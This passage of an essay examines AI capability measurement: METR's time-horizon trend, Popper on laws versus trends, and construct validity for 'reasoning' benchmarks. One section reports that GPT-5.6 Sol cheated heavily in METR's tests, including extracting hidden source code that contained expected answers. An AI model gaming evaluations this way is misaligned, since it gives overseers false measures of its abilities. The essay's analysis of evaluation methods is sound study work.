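Some of the difference comes from the change in tasks. For models released since 2023, the old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days. The new suite lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, so the growth between them is steeper.

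The trend has predicted moderately well the time horizons of models that weren't used to fit it. On the new suite, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes. With a doubling time of 207 days, the horizon would have reached five to six hours by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured about 12 hours for that model, roughly twice what the older rate implied. This is a mild failure, since the error margins on a single model are often a factor of two in each direction.

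Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth but point out that it is "entirely empirical", because the horizon estimates do not use release dates. They also calculated a plain ability score for each model. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show a general ability score labelled in units of human time.

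METR last added a model to the chart in May 2026, when it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published a larger update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially on a suite of much longer, more open-ended tasks. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

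The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart misleads about real work even in software. According to Naam, the 80% horizon on actual tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of the chart implies. Employees know their own code and finish faster than METR's contractors, which would make horizons on real work shorter but would not by itself make them grow more slowly. If Naam's comparison is sound, the exponential trend holds for tasks that a program can score, and the growth rate on other tasks is still unknown.

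### Popper on laws and trends

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished laws from trends. A law is a universal statement about what happens whenever certain conditions hold. A trend, such as population growth, occurs over a particular stretch of history, and it may last for centuries and then change within a decade. Popper was criticizing historicists, who believed they could discover laws of historical development and use them to predict the future. He thought they mistook trends for laws because they could not imagine the underlying conditions changing.

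The growth of the horizon is a trend in this sense. A model's release date does not determine its horizon, and GPT-2 would still have had a horizon of 2 seconds if OpenAI had held it back until 2025. The growth depends on companies investing more, using more computing power and putting more effort into research. Kwa and colleagues expected that slower growth in computing power could slow the trend, and that training models to act over many steps, or using them to automate research, could speed it up.

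People can also decide to end these conditions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary slowdown among the leading developers. Nguyen and Fithian write that METR's chart had already helped to start the campaign for a slowdown. Popper called this influence of a prediction on the predicted event the *Oedipus effect*, and it does not occur with Boyle's law, since publishing the law has no effect on gases.

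A defender of the trend can reply that a trend can be derived even if it depends on conditions. Popper agreed that scientists can explain trends. He explained why a thread breaks with a law (threads of this kind break under more than one pound) and a particular fact (someone hung two pounds on this one). Explaining a trend likewise requires laws and a description of how the conditions changed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the horizon h is proportional to C^s, where C is the computing power used in training and s is a constant, and that developers double C every m months. The horizon would then double every m/s months. With s = 1 and m = 7, the doubling time is seven months, close to the one Kwa and colleagues found. If investment slowed and m rose to 14, the doubling time would also rise to 14 months. Such a law would make the forecast conditional on growth in computing power, so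 we would know when to expect the trend to break.

In this example, a theory of networks might reduce the relation between h and C, but not the value of m, which is a fact about companies and their budgets. Nobody has established such a relation for the horizon, although researchers have found relations of a similar form for other measures of capability within single model families.

It is also unclear which conditions belong in the derivation. Jordan (1963) argues in *Philosophy and Ideology* that forecasts based on trends are unreliable because we can never be sure that we have considered every condition. According to the Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026, found that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. METR was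 confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and it attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. A derivation from training compute alone would have missed this acceleration. The derivation would also have to allow for feedback, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors, and growth may not stay exponential as a result.

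### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

Any law about horizons also needs a definite value of h for each model. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task disallows. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how one scores these attempts.

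| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Even if time horizons doubled every 89 days, an increase that large would take more than a year. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots.

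The three rules for scoring cheating arguably measure different things, whereas the comparison suggests a single quantity measured by a broken instrument. Counting cheating as success measures how long a task the model can get past the scoring program by any means. Counting it as failure measures how long a task the model will complete within the rules, which depends on its tendency to cheat as well as its skill. Discarding the attempts is closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, which sets aside outputs that were not directed at the task. It also has the weakness they warned about, since METR had no data left for several informative long tasks.

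A horizon's dependence on a scoring rule doesn't rule out its use in a law. The heat needed to warm a gas also depends on whether its pressure or its volume is held constant, but physicists can calculate how the two values are related. Nobody has a comparable formula for converting a METR horizon under one scoring rule into a horizon under another, so researchers have to choose the rule before seeing the results, as METR did, and use it for every model.

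Even with a consistent rule, the measurement can do little to test the trend. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly because of its scores on other benchmarks and partly because of the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one doubtful measurement, but if researchers accept or reject a time horizon based on how well it fits the trend, they can't also use it as evidence for the trend.

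The problem may affect only models that cheat often. For a model that rarely cheats, the three rules should give nearly the same horizon, and evaluators can check this using the records of its attempts. METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how much a model cheats, so clearer instructions might bring the three estimates closer together. But a theory that implied the standard horizon would still need a premise about which methods each task allows, and the people who wrote the task decide that.

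## "Reasoning" defined by a network of laws

Most of the regularities researchers have found in AI models concern scores, losses or human working time, and can be stated without the word "reasoning". Someone who wants laws about reasoning could instead write down a theory that uses the word, then build tests to fit it. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that benchmark designers should do this. He takes the method from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by the American psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

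### How laws give a word its meaning

Cronbach and Meehl were thinking of tests for attributes such as anxiety. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, and no single behaviour is the accepted standard for it. They called such an attribute a *construct*. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that it measures the construct its users say it measures. Kearns applies the term to AI and counts the capabilities of language models as constructs.

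In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. A psychologist could use X to predict sweating without interpreting what X measures. But if the psychologist says X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, and further studies become relevant. Scores on X also correlate with other students' ratings of how tense a person is (0.45), with how badly people think during painful electric shocks (0.55) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68). The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against the critic's interpretation.

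On this view, saying what anxiety is requires stating the laws in which it occurs. Cronbach and Meehl called a system of such laws a *nomological network*. Its laws may connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observable quantities, or constructs with other constructs. They may be statistical, so a correlation can count as one, but at least some must involve something observable. Psychologists know only some of the laws about anxiety, and Cronbach and Meehl accepted that psychologists therefore do not yet know precisely what anxiety is.

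A construct can stay in use after people stop relying on the standard that introduced it. People first judged temperature by touch. A column of mercury agreed roughly with touch but gave more regular results, and the kinetic theory later explained its expansion, so people stopped treating touch as the standard. People likewise accepted Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its scores agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and ask what had misled the teachers.

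Cronbach and Meehl also described how coaching can expose a bad test. The test measures something about pupils' intellect if coaching improves their schoolwork as well as their scores, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only the scores. The same check works for a model whose developer trained it for a benchmark.

### Four steps from "reasoning" to a score

Freiesleben's example of a network is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, named after three psychologists who studied how people's scores on mental tests correlate. It arranges abilities in three levels. The bottom level has over 80 narrow abilities and the top level has only the general factor, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which maps the theory onto AI. The middle level has broad abilities such as reasoning, short-term memory and visual processing, and one standard list has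 16 of them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

The first of Freiesleben's four steps is to write down the network. It defines reasoning as a weighted combination of narrow tasks, including continuing a sequence, drawing conclusions from premises and planning several moves ahead. It also includes the relations between reasoning and other abilities. In his example, reasoning should correlate positively with working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, and should be independent of emotional intelligence. The network can also include a general factor, which would explain the positive relations.

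In the second step, researchers build a benchmark for each narrow task. One item might be to continue the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, where the only correct answer is 21. The items must represent the task well and not appear in the models' training text. Benchmarks that different teams build for the same task should agree. Scores used to choose a model for filling in tax forms should also predict how well models do that job.

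Researchers then combine the task scores into one score for each ability, including reasoning, and compare how these scores correlate across many models with the correlations in the network. *Convergent analysis* checks that related abilities correlate, and *discriminant analysis* checks that unrelated ones do not. (Freiesleben credits both to Cronbach and Meehl, who had the idea, but the terms come from a 1959 paper by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske.) The fourth step is to resolve any conflict by changing the benchmarks or the network.

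Researchers now mostly do the reverse, often starting with a benchmark and calling what it measures "reasoning". For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. Freiesleben cites the review as evidence that many benchmarks also measure abilities they are not meant to.

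This kind of hierarchy implies specific correlations between tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that every task has a loading of 0.8 on its broad ability and every broad ability has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor. Two reasoning tasks should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A reasoning task and a memory task are connected only through the general factor, so they should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.31. This difference would be the evidence that "reasoning" refers to something narrower than general ability.

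The gap is much smaller among AI models. Applying the same hierarchy to Epoch AI's median correlations, 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them, gives a correlation between broad abilities of about 0.68/0.79, or 0.86. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's categories are not those of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. But it suggests that discriminant analysis would have difficulty early on, and that reasoning and emotional intelligence are unlikely to be independent in AI models.

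### Rival accounts of validity

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler account. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. Correlations alone cannot establish this. The loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the brightness of lightning, but an instrument that measures one does not measure the other.

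Freiesleben thinks this account asks too much of people who study language models. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. Research on models' inner workings might one day clarify this, but so far it has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition or recalling facts about Paris. A defender of the causal account could reply that nobody should claim to measure a model's capabilities yet. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because capability words can help people describe and predict what a model does even if nobody has settled whether the capabilities exist.

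The other rival is the inferential account, which Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined. They asked whether people are justified in what they conclude from a score and in how they use it. This approach also avoids the question of whether reasoning exists inside a model. Freiesleben objects that it makes validity depend on so much, including the ethical consequences of using the test, that it does little to clarify what reasoning is. He adds that even Kane thought inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. The two accounts may therefore be compatible, with the network giving "reasoning" its meaning and the inferential account governing how scores are used.

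Borsboom's main objection is that few psychological terms, if any, appear in a network of laws detailed enough to pick out a single attribute. If "intelligence" means whatever correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour, many different attributes fit the description. Freiesleben replies that psychologists lack detailed networks partly because it is hard to get the same people to take many tests, whereas researchers can easily give a language model more of them.

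That reply works only if the extra tests reveal differences in how capabilities relate to one another. If every capability correlated at 0.86 with every other, one could swap "reasoning" and "reading" in the laws that connect capabilities, and the laws would all still be true. Only the tasks would distinguish the two, because syllogisms test reasoning and questions about a passage test reading. "Reasoning" would then get its meaning from its list of tasks, and the laws between capabilities would add almost nothing.

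### High reasoning and low working memory

Freiesleben mentions one conflict that may already have appeared. Some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, although the human theory leads us to expect the two to go together. One study he cites, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests for this by adapting human tests of ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. Its co-authors include Kevin McGrew, a leading developer of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory.

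| Points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, out of 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory, out of 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Working memory for text, out of 2 | 2 | 2 |
| For sound, out of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| For images and video, out of 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Across these forms, out of 2 | 0 | 1 |

GPT-5 scored 7 for reasoning and 4 for working memory, which looks like a mild version of the mismatch. But it got full marks on the working memory tests that use text, and lost all six missing points on those that involve sound, images or video. Later models may have a different pattern of scores.

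Cronbach and Meehl listed three things that can be wrong when a prediction fails, and all three are possible here. One is that the test may not measure the construct. A person who cannot repeat a tune has normally heard it, but GPT-4 could not process sound, so its score of zero for auditory working memory is no evidence about its memory.

The network may also be wrong about AI models. On text alone, GPT-4 got full marks for working memory and none for reasoning, which would be strange in a person. Freiesleben's source for the link between the two is a 1990 paper by Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal, who asked in its title whether reasoning ability is little more than working-memory capacity. A transformer can access every word in its prompt, so it may easily keep track of a short list, and something else may limit its reasoning. But the evidence for this is weak because the text part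 of the working-memory test has only two points, and a model that has both cannot show any improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5's better handling of long documents shows up in its reading score.

Finally, the study may be the wrong kind for testing the prediction. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes how abilities correlate across many people, so a test would need scores from many models. Reasoning and working memory scores both rose from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as a positive correlation would lead us to expect, but two models are very little evidence. Even if every model were better at reasoning than at working memory by adult standards, the two scores could still correlate perfectly across models.

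A single odd profile can still be informative. Suppose that reasoning and working memory correlate at 0.7 among people (another invented figure) and that the scores follow bell curves. People two standard deviations above average in reasoning would then typically be about 1.4 above average in working memory, and only about one in forty of them would be below average. If most AI models with high reasoning scores had poor working memory by human standards, that would be good evidence that they are not part of the population the theory describes.

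Freiesleben recommends that researchers who find a conflict should often doubt the benchmarks first, because machine-learning researchers have only recently begun to validate them. This seems right for the working-memory scores, but as a general policy it could protect the theory from ever failing. As a safeguard, Cronbach and Meehl required anyone who changes the test or the network to check the change against new data. They also held that changing the network redefines the construct. On their account, a researcher who drops the link with working memory for AI models is using "reasoning" in a new sense.

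### Tests designed for people

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop giving models human tests and develop tests specifically for AI. They call it an "ontological error" to take the results of human tests as strong evidence that models have humanlike traits. Psychologists build these tests on theories about people and calibrate them on a particular human population. Similarly, a bathroom scale that estimates body fat from electrical resistance uses a formula fitted to measurements of people, and it might well show a percentage for a watermelon too. Sühr and colleagues also raise more familiar problems, such as test items in the training text and scores that change with superficial changes to the prompt.

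*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that validating the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory on people, however thoroughly, cannot establish whether the adapted items in Hendrycks and colleagues' approach measure the same property in a machine. The equal weighting of the ten abilities was also chosen for AI, so the evidence for the theory does not extend to it. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that a network of laws for language models could be completely different from the human one.

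Freiesleben accepts much of this. He warns that models may have memorized items from published psychological tests, and he thinks the network of laws for AI may eventually differ from the human one. He starts from the human theory partly because it is well developed, and partly because people who hear that a model can reason will take "reason" to mean what it means for a person. A technical definition should match that understanding.

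This is a good reason to choose the human network if one wants to keep the word "reasoning", but it is not a reason to think that the network's laws hold for AI. If researchers follow Sühr and colleagues instead, they may find constructs that fit AI models better and obey more reliable laws. They would still need a separate argument for calling any of those constructs "reasoning".

### How a network would make reduction possible

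A network that survived these tests would contain something that a list of benchmarks lacks. Take the law that models with better working memory reason better. It would apply to any adequate benchmark for the two abilities, including ones that nobody has written yet, so replacing "reasoning" with the name of one benchmark would remove part of its content. Freiesleben describes how to build such a network for AI but does not build and test one. Nobody can therefore say how well its laws would predict the scores of new models or which exceptions they would have. (He does not discuss reduction. Applying his network to that question is an extension of his argument.)

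The philosopher David Lewis explained, in papers from 1970 and 1972, how a theory can define its own terms. Let T(r, w) stand for all the theory's claims about reasoning, r, and working memory, w. Assume that all the other words in these claims are already understood. Replacing the two names with variables gives the weaker claim that some x and y make T(x, y) true. Lewis then defined r and w as the only such pair.

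He compared this to a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr Body and then describes what each of them did. If we discover that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did those things, and that nobody else fits, we can conclude without any further assumption that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

If a theory of neural networks implied that T is true of two internal quantities, a and b, and of no other pair, it would follow that reasoning is a and working memory is b. Nagel treated a bridge principle as an extra assumption that a scientist had to adopt or test, but on Lewis's account it follows from the definitions of the terms and the discovery of what fills their roles. The laws that define these terms would follow too, since T(a, b) states them in the lower-level theory's own terms.

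The 1972 paper allows an imperfect fit, so a term can name whatever comes close enough to the role its theory describes. This resembles Schaffner's allowance for corrected laws. But Lewis thought at the time that if several different sets of things filled the roles equally well, the terms would name nothing. Borsboom's objection is therefore just as serious here. If swapping "reasoning" and "reading" made no law false, the network of laws would not determine which quantity was which.

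Laws that state only correlations leave even more candidates for each role. Among models trained on the same text, training loss correlates with scores on many tests, so it might fill the roles of several capabilities at once. Lewis defined psychological states by their causal roles. Pain, for instance, is the state that injuries typically cause and that typically makes people cry out or pull away. A comparable network for AI would include causal claims about processes within a single model, for example that interfering with its working memory makes it reason worse. Transfer experiments could supply some of these laws, though their results have so far been irregular.

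Freiesleben preferred the network of laws because it does not require capabilities to exist inside the model. But Lewis's route to reduction requires something to fill each role, and adding causal laws brings the network of laws closer to Borsboom's account. A defender of Freiesleben could appeal to Nagel, who asked only that someone derive the laws. A theory of neural networks might imply that two composite scores rise together across models, without identifying either score with anything specific inside a model. This derivation would satisfy Nagel's formal conditions if the theory also gave a way to calculate each score from a neural network's description.

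### A theory that may be false

People used words like "reasoning" and "memory" long before psychologists computed correlations. In "Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes" (1981), Paul Churchland argued that everyday talk about the mind is itself a theory, with laws we seldom state. For example, someone who fears that it will rain wants it not to rain, and someone who believes that P, and that if P then Q, will also believe that Q, barring confusion or distraction. On Churchland's view, words such as "belief" get their meaning from a network of laws like these.

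If everyday psychology is a theory, it can be false, and Churchland thought it probably was. He complained that it explains almost nothing about sleep, learning or mental illness, that it has hardly advanced since the ancient Greeks, and that it fits poorly with what we know about human beings from other sciences. He expected neuroscience to replace it, as chemists replaced the theory of phlogiston. Jerry Fodor and others replied that it predicts what people will do far better than any alternative. If a colleague agrees by phone to meet at the airport on Thursday, they will usually be there, and no neuroscientist could predict that from the state of their brain.

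This success matters less for AI models than for people, because everyday psychology could be broadly true of human beings and still be false of language models. Suppose it includes the law that someone who can solve a problem can also solve it with the names changed. The studies of renamed arithmetic problems that Kearns cites show that this law fails for some models. If the law is part of what "can reason" means, then calling those models reasoners makes a false prediction about them.

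Churchland's claim makes it more likely that capability talk is a theory than its critics might expect, because a false theory is still a theory. But this holds only if people who say that a model can reason are committed to the laws that hold for humans. Their reaction when a model breaks one of these laws shows whether they are. If they stop saying that the model can reason, the law was part of what they meant. If they still say it can and describe its abilities as uneven, they had only expected the law to hold. Hendrycks and colleagues kept their terms and described the profiles of current models as "jagged". They gave GPT-5 10 out of 10 for mathematics and 0 out of 10 for storing long-term memories, and did not conclude that "mathematical ability" was the wrong term.

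Keeping the word "reasoning" need not be a mistake, because people can also lose one ability while keeping others. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, but he scored above average on an intelligence test two years later, and his doctors still called him intelligent. Correlations between abilities across people do not imply that one ability will fail when another does. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* takes the interdependence of human abilities as a reason to expect balanced abilities from an AI system. That may be a sensible standard for judging whether a model has general intelligence, but it is not a law about how models behave.

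Psychology may also have fewer laws to borrow than its vocabulary suggests. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends dropping the idea of nomological networks. *Theory Construction Methodology* finds pockets of good theory in psychology but no shared programme for building it, and repeats Walter Mischel's remark that psychologists avoid using each other's theories. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory is a relatively strong case, since it draws on over a century of factor analysis, but "theory of mind" and "moral judgement" may have much less support.

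Terms borrowed from one subject can lead to real laws in another. In the eighteenth century, experimenters began to speak of electricity as a fluid, which led them to expect that it would behave like water. Some of these expectations were right, such as that the current flowing into a junction of wires equals the current flowing out. Others were wrong, such as that electricity would leak from a cut wire as water does from a cut pipe. Physicists had to experiment on wires to find out which expectations held. Similarly, reasoning is linked to working memory in people, which suggests that the two may also be linked in AI models. To test this, researchers could give a hundred models a text-only memory test that is hard enough for their scores to differ, and then check whether those scores correlate more strongly with reasoning than with reading.
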